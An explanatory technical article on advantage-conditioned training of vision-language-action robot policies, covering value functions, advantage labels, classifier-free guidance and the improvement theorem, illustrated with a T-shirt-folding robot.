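# Advantage-conditioned training for improving vision-language-action robot policies

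## Robot policies trained by imitation, and what an advantage label adds

Advantage-conditioned training improves a robot's policy, the neural network that picks its actions, using recordings of both good and bad attempts. In one test task from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, the method's best-known user, a two-armed robot has 200 seconds to take a T-shirt from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it in a corner of the table. People first taught the robot by remotely steering its arms through many folds. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π∗0.6* that training on high-quality demonstrations produced a policy with a high success rate but a slow pace. More demonstrations of the same kind would mostly have taught it the same pace. In a stricter version of the task, the collar had to end facing up. From one awkward starting position, the policy often left it facing down,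 and the researchers wanted to remove this mistake.

### From camera images to motion

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, controls the robot. It takes in camera images, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction in words, and it outputs motor commands. The folding robot has one camera between its arms and one on each wrist, and its arms receive fifty sets of commands a second. The company's model, π∗0.6, first produces a short text naming the next sub-task (such as "pick up the coffee cup"). A separate block of 860 million weights, the action expert, then generates the motion.

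The policy outputs commands in action chunks, which are short sequences of future actions produced all at once. At fifty commands a second, the robot needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through the network takes 100 to 150 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, so each pass has to produce several commands. Chunks are also large. For two six-jointed arms with a gripper each, one second of motion is 50 × 14 = 700 numbers, which have to be consistent with one another.

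To generate those numbers the action expert uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion technique behind image generators. Generation starts from random noise in the shape of a chunk, and the network moves that noise, in small steps, towards a usable motion. Training teaches the direction of the steps. Take a demonstrated chunk *a*, draw Gaussian noise *z*, pick a random point *u* between 0 and 1, and mix the two: $a_u = (1-u)z + ua$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture along with *u*, the observation *o* and the instruction *ℓ*, and the loss penalises any departure from the straight line between noise and action:

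$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(a_u, u, o, \ell) - (a - z)\rVert^2\right]$$

For a single joint angle, with 0.6 demonstrated and −0.4 drawn as noise, the halfway mixture is 0.1 and the correct output is 1.0. Many pairs of noise and action produce the same mixture, so the network learns the average direction at each point. Different starting noise still leads to different actions, so if some teachers fold the left sleeve first and others the right, the model can reproduce both habits. A network that predicted one average action would output a motion between the two. The formula follows *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025). Amin and colleagues write the target with the opposite sign, noise minus action, which only reverses the direction in which the sampler steps.

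### Why imitation stops short

A VLA trained only on demonstrations learns by imitation. *ReGuide* (2026) defines imitation learning as fitting a policy to expert demonstrations by minimising a supervised loss. The flow-matching loss is one example. Robotics companies like this kind of training because it is stable and scales well.

Imitation also limits how well a policy can perform. Suppose the teachers took 120 seconds on average to fold a shirt, with some folds taking 80 seconds and others 170. A perfect imitator would reproduce that spread, so it would also average 120 seconds. Amin and colleagues state that imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, which is a claim about average performance. The data include the 80-second folds, but the loss gives them no more weight than the slow ones.

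Real imitators fall below the ceiling because errors compound. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's account for general readers, describes how this happens. If the gripper closes in slightly the wrong spot, the robot ends up in a situation a little unlike anything in the training data, where the network is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. This affects a language model that returns one static answer less, because no physical world reacts to each of its errors. Even if mistakes never grew, a 1 per cent chance in each of 100 chunks of a slip that the robot could not undo would mean that only 37 per cent of the folds would finish. This is consistent with the company's experience that it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but very hard to get one to succeed every time.

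The robot's own attempts include situations that the demonstrations lack, but training it to copy all of them would reinforce its mistakes. An operator can take over in the middle of a fold and show the recovery. This helps with gross errors, but people misjudge when to step in, and their corrections do little to improve overall speed. The alternative is to grade the robot's actions.

### Reward, value and advantage

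Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy using grades, whereas imitation trains it to copy examples. The grades are based on a reward, a number assigned to each time step. RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), the recipe from Amin and colleagues, uses a simple reward of −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the robot succeeds and a large penalty if it fails. To keep the numbers round, this section assumes one step per second and a penalty of 250.

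The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Finishing a shirt in 120 seconds gives a return of −120, while failing at the 200-second limit gives −200 − 250 = −450. A faster success therefore always has a higher return than a slower one, and any success has a higher return than a timeout.

The value of a situation is the return still to come from it, averaged over what may happen next. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict this number from the observation and the instruction. Suppose the shirt lies flat after 100 seconds. From there, nine attempts in ten finish in another 50 seconds, and the tenth runs out of time after another 100 seconds and receives the penalty. The value of the flat shirt is 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−350) = −80, and the risk of failure accounts for nearly half of that.

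An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the value function expected at that point. Textbooks write it as $A(o,a) = Q(o,a) - V(o)$, where *V* is the value and *Q* is the expected return if the robot takes action *a* and afterwards carries on as usual. Amin and colleagues estimate it from the recording. They add up the rewards over the next *N* steps, add the value of the situation where the robot ends up, and subtract the value of the situation where it began:

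$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

With *N* = 10, a clean first fold that raises the value from −80 to −60 in ten seconds has an advantage of −10 − 60 + 80 = +10, which means the robot is ten seconds ahead of what was expected. If an arm instead drags the shirt out of shape and the value falls to −95, the advantage is −10 − 95 + 80 = −25.

The conference paper shows a recorded case of the second kind. The left arm swings up and crumples the folded shirt, but the robot recovers and the episode ends in success. A grade for the whole episode would count the crumpling as good performance, whereas the value function gives that stretch a negative advantage. A value function can also locate an error that happens well before the visible failure. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot using an espresso machine picks up the portafilter (the handled filter basket)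 at a bad angle and only later struggles to insert it. If the value function recognises bad grasps, its value will drop at the grasp.

The value function estimates the return expected under the reference policy, which is whatever behaviour produced the data, whether human, robot or a mixture. Once faster folds enter the data, the expected return rises, and an action that used to have a positive advantage may no longer have one.

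### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Offline reinforcement learning applies these grades to a fixed dataset, with no new attempts while the network trains. This is useful for robots partly because collecting new attempts after every small change to the network's weights would take too long. For the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts in each round, and each attempt could last up to 200 seconds, so a round could take as much as 17 hours of robot time.

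The danger is extrapolation. No recording corrects the estimated value of an action that nobody tried, and a policy that searches for high values will tend to find the places where the estimate is too high. Offline methods therefore usually keep the new policy close to the reference policy, and the standard measure of closeness is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

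The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the reference policy grips a shirt by the hem 40 per cent of the time and by the sleeve 60 per cent, while a new policy grips by the hem 75 per cent of the time and by the sleeve 25 per cent. The divergence is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.40) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.60), or about 0.25 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the reference policy never takes, the divergence is infinite.

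### The method in outline

Advantage conditioning can produce a shift like that one, from 40 to 75 per cent, with an ordinary imitation loss. It first labels each recorded action positive if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy then learns to imitate all of the recordings, with the label as an additional input. When the policy is run, the label is set to positive.

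Of ten recorded grips, four are by the hem and six by the sleeve. Three of the hem grips and one of the sleeve grips are labelled positive. A plain imitator grips the hem four times in ten, while a policy with the label set to positive does so three times in four, because three of the four positive grips are by the hem. It still sometimes grips the sleeve, since that worked once. Both actions were already in the data, and the label changes only how often the policy uses each one. Frans and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of reweighting improves on the reference policy.

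RECAP keeps the six negative grips rather than discarding them and imitating only the other four. Physical Intelligence's reason is that models generalise best with a lot of data. A clumsy fold still contains information about how cloth moves and how the arms respond.

### Where the idea came from

Conditioning a policy on reward is older than VLAs. In December 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* proposed that a network take the desired reward as input and output the actions that earn it, instead of predicting rewards. *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, by Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine, appeared the same month. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's policy training as a variant of the advantage conditioning in that paper. In 2021, *Decision Transformer*, by Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues, recast the approach as sequence modelling conditioned on the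 desired future return.

Returns, however, depend partly on luck. If a shirt happens to come out of the basket nearly flat, the robot will get a good return even if it folds clumsily, and a network trained on returns will associate the clumsy folding with success. An advantage corrects for this by subtracting the return already expected from a nearly flat shirt. In *ACT* (2024), Gao, Wu and colleagues gave this sensitivity to chance as a reason for moving beyond *Decision Transformer*. Their model trains on estimated advantages and is given a desired advantage when it runs. *A2PO* (2024) likewise conditioned a policy on the advantages of all its training data, whereas earlier methods had reweighted the data and lost some of its variety.

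*Advantage-Conditioned Diffusion* (2023), by Jakub Grudzien Kuba, Pieter Abbeel and Levine, brought the idea to diffusion models. According to Frans and colleagues, it supported only one condition, an advantage of zero, and relied on a further round of rejection sampling, which draws candidate actions and discards some. Their own method, CFGRL (May 2025), dropped the rejection step and linked policy improvement to classifier-free guidance, which combines a model's predictions with and without the label during sampling. RECAP (November 2025) applied a binary label of this sort to a full-size VLA on real robots.

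Other groups have since adopted the recipe. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a VLA for desktop manipulation, trains with the same text label as RECAP, "Advantage: positive". *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses an adapted RECAP as its baseline for offline RL. Much of this line of research still shares one author, Levine, who co-wrote the 2019 and 2023 papers as well as CFGRL and RECAP.

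The latest criticism comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026), which found that policies with a plain advantage input often ignored it and fell back on ordinary imitation. The experiments used benchmark tasks and gave the policy an exact advantage value, while RECAP gives a large VLA a two-valued label, so the result may not apply to RECAP. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the label affects behavior, since a network can train on thousands of correct labels and act the same whichever one it receives.

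## Why conditioning on advantage should improve a policy

Frans and colleagues prove that a policy using its advantage label properly has an expected return at least as high as the reference policy's, provided that the advantages are exact and a few other conditions hold. The argument starts with a single decision and then extends to a whole task.

### Reweighting a single decision

Suppose a robot can pick up a crumpled shirt by the sleeve, the collar or the hem, and the reference policy uses these grips 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With a reward of −1 per second, a sleeve grip has an advantage of −10, a collar grip +2 and a hem grip +22. The average advantage, weighted by how often the reference policy uses each grip, is zero: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 0. This is true of any reference policy, because its value is the average return over the actions it takes.

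Now choose a function *f* that turns each advantage into a weight. Multiply the reference probabilities by the weights, and divide by the total so that they again add up to one:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)\, f(A(o,a))}{Z(o)}, \qquad Z(o) = \sum_{a'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a' \mid o)\, f(A(o,a'))$$

Frans and colleagues call the result a product policy. The function must be non-negative, because probabilities cannot be negative, and non-decreasing, so that a better action never gets a smaller weight than a worse one. The proof also assumes that the function is bounded. Multiplying the probabilities of the three grips by weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to 0.43. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives the new probabilities, which are 23, 35 and 42 per cent. The average advantage rises from 0 to 7.6, so the robot should finish 7.6 seconds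 sooner on average.

No choice of numbers could have made it fall. The average advantage under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\, f(A)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f(A)]}$$

By Chebyshev's sum inequality, when two quantities rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. If two actions with advantages $A_1$ and $A_2$ are drawn independently from the reference policy, the one with the higher advantage has at least as high a weight, so $(A_1 - A_2)(f(A_1) - f(A_2))$ is never negative. Its average over all pairs, $2\,\mathbb{E}[A f(A)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[f(A)]$, is therefore zero or more. Advantages average zero under the reference policy, so the second term vanishes and the numerator above is also zero or more. It is zero only if every action that the reference policy takes gets the same weight, as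 happens when a policy's actions don't depend on its label.

### From one decision to a whole task

Folding a shirt takes many decisions, and each advantage assumes that the reference policy will make all the later ones. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, removes this limitation. Suppose the crumpled shirt has a value of −120. If the robot uses the new policy for one grip and then returns to the reference policy, its expected return is −120 + 7.6 = −112.4. At the following decision the new policy again does at least as well, on average, as the reference policy would, so using it for one more decision cannot lower the expected return. Repeating the step until the task ends gives the return of the new policy itself:

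$$V_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t + V_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{t+1})] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t + r_{t+1} + V_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{t+2})] \le \dots \le V_\pi(o_t)$$

Each of these inequalities depends on the average advantage being non-negative in whatever situation the new policy has reached. That includes situations that are rare in the recordings, where advantage estimates are least reliable.

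### The exponential case

The theorem leaves the choice of *f* wide open. One choice follows from a common way of keeping a policy near its data, KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy. For a single situation the problem is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

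where β sets the price of moving away. In the shirt example β has units of seconds per nat, so at β = 10 the policy should move another nat only if it saves at least ten seconds.

The solution is a product policy with an exponential weight, $\pi^*(a \mid o) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)\exp(A(o,a)/\beta)/Z(o)$. Taking logarithms gives $A = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$, and substituting this for $A$ in the objective gives $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

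The exponential weight therefore keeps the policy closest to the reference for a given average advantage. Other non-decreasing functions also improve the policy, but they move it somewhat further from the reference for the same gain. For example, squaring the weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 gives an average advantage of 13.7 at a distance of 0.57 nats, while an exponential weight reaches 13.7 at 0.54 nats.

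Amin and colleagues present the exponential formula as the solution for a whole task. Zhou and Levine more carefully state that it holds for fixed states. Over a whole task, the policy also affects which states come next, and the best action now depends on how the improved policy will act later.

The RECAP paper uses β for two quantities with opposite effects. It is first the KL penalty, as above, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. A few lines later it is the exponent on the label's probability, where a larger β moves the policy further from the reference. If *f* is the exponential function, the two quantities are reciprocals, so a penalty of 2 corresponds to an exponent of ½. Frans and colleagues write *w* for the exponent, which is the guidance weight, and β for the penalty.

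### How the label supplies the weights

In advantage conditioning, the weights come from counting labels. Suppose we have 100 recordings of the crumpled shirt, divided among the grips as before, and the label is positive for 10 of the 50 sleeve grips, 15 of the 30 collar grips and 18 of the 20 hem grips. The same grip can get different labels because what happens afterwards varies. Hem grips make up 18 of the 43 positive recordings, so the conditioned policy uses the hem 42 per cent of the time.

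This is the same 42 per cent as before, because the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 are the chances of a positive label for each grip. Bayes' rule gives the general relation, with *I* for the advantage indicator:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o, I{=}1) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)\; p(I{=}1 \mid o,a)}{p(I{=}1 \mid o)}$$

The denominator is the same for all actions, so it only rescales the result. If the chance of a positive label never falls as the advantage rises, imitating the positive recordings produces a product policy, and the theorem applies.

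Read in the other direction, the equation yields the weights without anyone having to model them. Dividing the conditioned policy by the reference policy leaves the label's probability times a constant, and raising that ratio to the power *w* strengthens or weakens its effect:

$$\pi_w(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o, I{=}1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{w}$$

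At *w* = 0 this is the reference policy, and at *w* = 1 it is the plain conditioned policy. A flow-matching model never calculates these probabilities, but taking logarithms turns the powers and products into sums, so the sampler can add up the model's predictions with and without the label.

Amin and colleagues shorten the derivation by setting the ratio equal to the label's probability. For the hem grip, the ratio is 0.42/0.20 = 2.1, which is too large to be a probability. Their equation omits the factor of 0.43, which is the same for every grip and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. *DexPIE* (2026), which applies the theorem to dexterous robots, includes this factor as a constant that does not depend on the action.

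The obvious alternative is an optimality predictor, a separate network that estimates how likely each action is to be good. Frans and colleagues give three reasons to avoid it. Its probabilities would need the right normalisation, which is hard to calculate. Following its gradients could also lead the sampler to actions that the predictor wrongly rates as good, especially far from the data. And it would have to be accurate for the partly noisy actions that the sampler produces along the way, as well as for finished ones.

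Some robotics papers connect the label to the exponential formula. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a VLA trained with a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next), assumes that the probability of a positive label is proportional to the exponential of the advantage. Conditioning on the label would then give the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem. But a label made with a threshold does not fit this assumption, because once an action is almost certain to be labelled positive, increasing its advantage can hardly raise that probability, whereas the exponential keeps growing. The improvement theorem does not need the assumption, so the argument for conditioning still holds.

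The connection becomes exact if we replace the advantage with the logarithm of the label's probability. The derivation in the last section still holds, with β = 1/*w*. Guidance at weight *w* therefore finds the best trade-off between a high log-probability of the positive label and a low KL divergence. Whether that produces good folding depends on how well the label tracks the advantage.

### Raising the guidance weight

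Applying different guidance weights to the three grips gives these policies:

| Guidance weight *w* | Sleeve | Collar | Hem | Average advantage (seconds) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 35% | 42% | 7.6 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 8% | 29% | 63% | 13.7 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 87% | 19.3 | 1.15 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 22 | 1.61 |

At *w* = 2, for instance, the weights become 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81, and their products with the reference probabilities are 0.020, 0.075 and 0.162. Dividing these by their sum, 0.257, gives the third row. Each increase of 1 in *w* multiplies the odds of hem against sleeve by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The collar grip becomes more common at first, because its weight is higher than the sleeve grip's, and then less common as the hem grip takes up most of the probability.

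As *w* increases, each second saved requires a larger increase in divergence from the reference policy. Moving from *w* = 0 to 1 saves 7.6 seconds and adds 0.18 nats of divergence, while moving from 2 to 4 saves another 5.7 seconds and adds 0.58 nats. The divergence can never exceed ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats here, because guidance can at most make the policy always choose the grip that the reference policy uses a fifth of the time. A fourth grip that never appears in the recordings would have zero probability at any *w*.

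Frans and colleagues state that a policy with a higher weight improves on one with a lower weight. For the average advantage at each decision, this again follows from Chebyshev's inequality, because the higher-weight policy is itself a product policy built on the lower-weight one. A small counterexample shows why it does not follow for the return over a whole task.

Suppose the robot can start by either flattening the shirt on the table or shaking it out in the air. If it flattens the shirt, it always finishes in 100 seconds. If it shakes the shirt, it then chooses between a fold that takes 40 seconds and one that takes 180. The reference policy picks each option half the time, so shaking takes 110 seconds on average and has a slightly lower advantage than flattening. With weights of exp(*A*/20), the reference policy averages 105 seconds, the policy at *w* = 1 averages 77, and the policy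 at *w* = 10 averages almost 100. At *w* = 10, the robot flattens nearly every shirt because the advantage was calculated from the reference policy, which chooses the slow fold as often as the fast one after shaking.

All of these policies still beat the reference, as the theorem promises. It makes no promise about how they compare with one another. Estimating the advantages again from the *w* = 1 policy's attempts would correct the ranking, since shaking now leads to a fast fold almost every time. (The CFGRL paper's acknowledgements thank Jie Ruan for pointing out an issue in a theorem in an earlier draft, without specifying which one.)

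### Where the guarantee can fail

Frans and colleagues describe their assumptions as idealised and name two, true advantages and exact sampling from the product policy. Neither holds on a real robot, so it matters how badly the argument fails without them. They had tested CFGRL only in simulation.

The value function can rank some actions wrongly and still improve the policy, as long as actions with higher true advantages tend to be more likely to get positive labels. At *w* = 1, the average gain equals the covariance between the probability of a positive label and the true advantage, divided by the overall share of positive labels. In the shirt example, that is 3.26/0.43 = 7.6 seconds. If the value function's errors swapped the label probabilities of the sleeve and the hem, the policy would choose the sleeve 70 per cent of the time and lose 5.2 seconds on average.

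A label can also mislead when the value function is perfect. RECAP calculates an action's advantage from what happened next in one recording, so luck affects the label. Suppose the robot can either tug the shirt hard or lift it steadily. The tug saves 10 seconds 70 per cent of the time and loses 40 seconds otherwise, so its average advantage is −5. The lift is equally likely to save 25 seconds or lose 15, so its average advantage is +5. With the threshold at zero, however, the tug gets a positive label 70 per cent of the time and the lift only 50. If the reference policy uses both equally, conditioning raises the share of tugs to 58 per cent and makes the policy 0.8 seconds slower on average. The label depends on whether an action beat expectations but not by how much, so an action can become less likely to get a positive label as its average advantage rises. This is an inference from how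 RECAP makes its labels, and Amin and colleagues' results don't show how often it happens on real tasks.

Exact sampling at *w* = 1 requires only that the network has learned the conditioned distribution correctly. At other weights, the sampler must also combine two predictions at every noise level, and Zhou and Levine describe the usual way of doing so as a practical approximation.

The proof also assumes that the current observation describes the situation completely, which Amin and colleagues say is not true in general. Suppose an operator folding shirts remembers which way the collar faces, but the camera image looks the same either way. She uses a quick fold when the collar is up and a careful fold when it is down, and the quick fold finishes ahead of the average while the careful one finishes behind it. Because the images look the same, every quick fold gets a positive label and every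 careful fold a negative one. A policy conditioned on the positive label will use the quick fold on all shirts, including those with the collar down, where nobody demonstrated it.

The theorem assumes a single reference policy that could take over at any moment. RECAP's data come from people and several older versions of the robot's policy, and whoever begins a stretch of folding usually continues it. Suppose a person would finish a flat shirt in 50 seconds and an older policy in 90, and each provides half of the recordings. The value is then −70. When both make the same next move, an advantage based on the rest of the episode is +20 for the person and −20 for the robot, so the label partly reflects who was in control. RECAP uses whole-episode advantages only in pre-training. Later it calculates advantages over a fixed number of steps and uses the value function to estimate the rest, which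 should reduce the problem.

RECAP also labels every human correction as positive, regardless of its estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always provide good corrective actions. For corrections, the improvement therefore depends on this assumption rather than on the theorem.

### Conditioning on a number instead of a label

The requirement that the weight never fall as the advantage rises has another consequence. Early methods gave the policy an advantage as a number and asked for a high one. Zhou and Levine analyse what classifier-free guidance does in that case. If the number *y* that the policy receives is the true advantage plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, guidance multiplies the reference policy by

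$$\exp\left(-\frac{w\,(y - A(o,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This weight peaks where the advantage equals the request and falls on both sides. A robot given a request of +2 will favor the collar grip. It will avoid the hem grip, which is 20 seconds better than requested, even more than the sleeve grip, which is 12 seconds worse. Raising *w* only makes it match the request more strictly. Requesting +30 would rank the grips correctly, but the network has no training examples with an advantage that high, and Zhou and Levine warn that such requests can produce bad actions.

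Their own solution, contrastive guidance, takes the difference between the predictions for a high request $y_+$ and a low request $y_-$. The squared advantages cancel in the subtraction, leaving a term linear in $A$. The resulting policy is the exponential one, with $1/\beta = w\,(y_+ - y_-)/\sigma^2$. For a given $\sigma$, $\beta$ therefore depends only on the product of the guidance weight $w$ and the gap between the requests. Consistent with this, different pairs of requests performed about equally well in their experiments once each had its best guidance weight.

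A two-valued label never penalises an action for being too good, since "positive" covers everything above the threshold, but it also does not distinguish a barely positive action from an excellent one. Zhou and Levine attribute CFGRL's weaker results in their comparison to this loss of information.

### Why a higher weight helps with a two-valued label

Suppose the two-valued label is always negative for the sleeve and always positive for the collar and the hem. The weights are then 0, 1 and 1, and raising them to any positive power changes nothing. Every guidance weight *w* above zero therefore gives the same policy, which never chooses the sleeve and chooses the collar 60 per cent of the time and the hem 40 per cent. Its average advantage is 10 seconds and its divergence is 0.69 nats. It still chooses the collar over the hem by three to two, as the reference policy does, although the hem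 is far better.

Frans and colleagues use a label of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. It is positive whenever the estimated advantage is zero or more, and their networks calculate that estimate from the state and the action alone. In theory, all values of *w* above zero should give the same policy, yet they report stronger policies with higher values, up to a point where performance breaks down. This conflict does not arise in their tests with goals instead of advantages, because there the weight on each action is the probability of reaching the goal, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

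Noisy labels could explain the effect in RECAP. Amin and colleagues define the probability of a positive label as 0 when the advantage is below the threshold and 1 when it is above, but they estimate the advantage from what happened next in a single recording. The same grip will therefore get a positive label in some recordings and a negative one in others, as in the table. A higher *w* will favour the grips with the most consistently positive labels. Noisy labels cannot explain CFGRL's results, because its labels don't have this randomness.

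The way the network generalises is a more likely explanation there, though this is also an inference. Zhou and Levine note that a dataset typically contains only one action for any given state. The network must therefore infer the label's effect from neighbouring states, where similar actions may have different labels, and it will tend to learn a gradual change instead of the sharp step. It then behaves as if an action near the threshold had, say, a 0.6 probability of a positive label, and an action further above it 0.95. A higher *w* moves the policy away from actions whose label is uncertain, usually towards better ones.

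Frans and colleagues found that a single network shared between the labelled and unlabelled predictions generally extrapolated better than two separate networks, which fits this account. They attribute the improvement to shared representations. The sampling procedure may also contribute. Midway through generation, a noisy action chunk could still become either a positive or a negative action, so the label is uncertain at that stage even if it is certain for the finished chunk.

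If the network's smoothing is the main cause, the effect of *w* should shrink as the data include more examples of each situation. A toy problem with many labelled actions per state would be enough to test this.

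## Labelling robot data with advantages

The shirt examples so far assumed that the advantages were known, but on a real robot they have to be estimated. In RECAP, the estimate starts with a person recording whether each attempt succeeded. For the evaluations, Amin and colleagues had annotators check several criteria per task, such as the quality of the fold and where the shirt ended up, or whether a cardboard box was damaged and stood stably on its stack. The criteria were then combined into a single yes or no. An attempt of 10,000 steps therefore yields one bit of human feedback, and any finer information has to come from the elapsed time and the value function.

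### From one bit to a value for every frame

The value function has the same design as the policy but a smaller backbone, with 670 million parameters against the policy's 4 billion. It receives the observation and the instruction, but not the action. For each recorded frame, Amin and colleagues add up the rewards from that point to the end of the attempt, and the network learns to predict the total. This is a Monte Carlo method, which means it learns from how attempts actually ended. A frame 4,000 steps before a success has a target of −4,000, and a frame from a failed attempt has a large negative target. The researchers divide each target by the task's maximum episode length, so targets for both short and long tasks fall between −1 and 0.

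The network divides this range into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The value is the average over the bins, where $v(b)$ is the return that bin $b$ stands for:

$$V(o_t,\ell)=\sum_{b} p_\phi(b \mid o_t,\ell)\,v(b)$$

Two different situations can have the same value. With a limit of 200 seconds, a shirt that will certainly be finished in 80 seconds has a value of −0.40. If failure has a value of −1, the bottom of the range, a shirt with an 80 per cent chance of success in 50 seconds and a 20 per cent chance of failure also has a value of 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.40. The distribution over the bins differs between the two cases, but the advantage uses only the average.

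### Calculating the advantage

Once the robot is collecting its own attempts, RECAP uses a lookahead of 50 steps, or one second of motion. With a limit of 10,000 steps (200 seconds at 50 commands a second), the penalty after normalisation is 0.0001 per step and 0.005 over the lookahead. The table shows possible outcomes from a starting value of −0.40.

| Next second | Value afterwards | Advantage | In time |
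|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as expected | −0.395 | −0.005 − 0.395 + 0.40 = 0 | on schedule |
| A clean fold | −0.39 | −0.005 − 0.39 + 0.40 = +0.005 | 1 second ahead |
| A slip | −0.43 | −0.005 − 0.43 + 0.40 = −0.035 | 7 seconds behind |

The value has to rise by 0.005 for the advantage to be zero. After the slip, the predicted time remaining rises from 80 to 86 seconds. One second has also passed, so the predicted total time has risen by seven seconds.

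If the 201 bins are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 0.005 apart, so the clean fold moves the prediction by only two bins and beats the schedule by only one. On a task with a 600-second limit, the same one-second gain would be a third of the gap between bins. The network can still represent this gain by shifting a little probability from one bin to the next, but it has to predict those probabilities accurately. The conference paper lists the choice of bins among the practical decisions that would benefit from more systematic study.

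During pre-training, RECAP instead uses the rest of the episode:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} - V(o_t)$$

In the paper's appendix, this sum starts at $t'=0$, the beginning of the episode. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the general formula in the main text starts at the current step, $t$. Suppose a robot is 100 seconds into a fold that takes 150, and the value function correctly predicts 50 more seconds. Summing from the current step gives the correct advantage, −50 + 50 = 0. Summing from the beginning gives −150 + 50 = −100, so late actions in ordinary folds would get very low advantages.

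The whole-episode version needs one prediction per example instead of two, so the value function can run while the policy trains. According to the conference paper, running it this way adds 5 to 10 per cent to training time.

### What the reward counts

The reward depends on both success and time, and the failure penalty determines how much one counts against the other. Suppose again that a failure has a value of −1 and that a shirt certain to be finished in 80 seconds has a value of −0.40. A shortcut saves two seconds but makes one attempt in a hundred fail. Its value is 0.99 × (−0.39) + 0.01 × (−1) = −0.396, which is slightly better than −0.40, so the labels will on average favour the shortcut. That may be acceptable for folding T-shirts, but the owner of an expensive espresso machine might prefer the slower, more reliable method. A large enough failure penalty would make the labels favour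 that method instead.

The reward does not account for force. If two folds take equally long and both pass, they have the same return, even if one strained the seams. The value function could hardly detect the strain, because the robot's observations consist of camera images and joint and gripper positions. Wear on the motors is even harder to capture, since it builds up over thousands of attempts and may never cause any one of them to fail.

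In a near-miss, such as when the robot knocks a cup and it wobbles without spilling, the value should fall if the network has learned that wobbling cups tend to spill, and it should rise again when the cup settles. The knock then gets a negative advantage and the recovery a positive one. But if the network has seen few spills, or if the whole wobble fits within one second, the advantages may not reflect the near-miss.

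The success criteria can cover some of these gaps. An espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter or spills the coffee, and the box criteria include damage. This works only for harm that an annotator can see, and the annotator must still label a slightly dented box as either a success or a failure.

### Luck and other noise

The further ahead an advantage estimate looks, the more luck affects the label. Suppose each second of folding randomly gains or loses time, with a standard deviation of one second, and a particular grip truly saves one second. With 80 seconds to go, the luck in a whole-episode estimate has a standard deviation of about nine seconds, so the grip has a positive advantage in only 54 per cent of recordings. With a one-second lookahead and a perfect value function, the figure is 84 per cent.

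The shorter lookahead depends more on the value function because it uses two of its predictions. If each is off by a random two seconds, label accuracy drops from 84 per cent to 63. In practice, frames one second apart look alike, so their errors will partly cancel. The whole-episode estimate has higher variance, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge, but labels that are right 54 per cent of the time are still useful if there are enough of them. Amin and colleagues report that this estimate works well in pre-training, where there is a great deal of data from many tasks.

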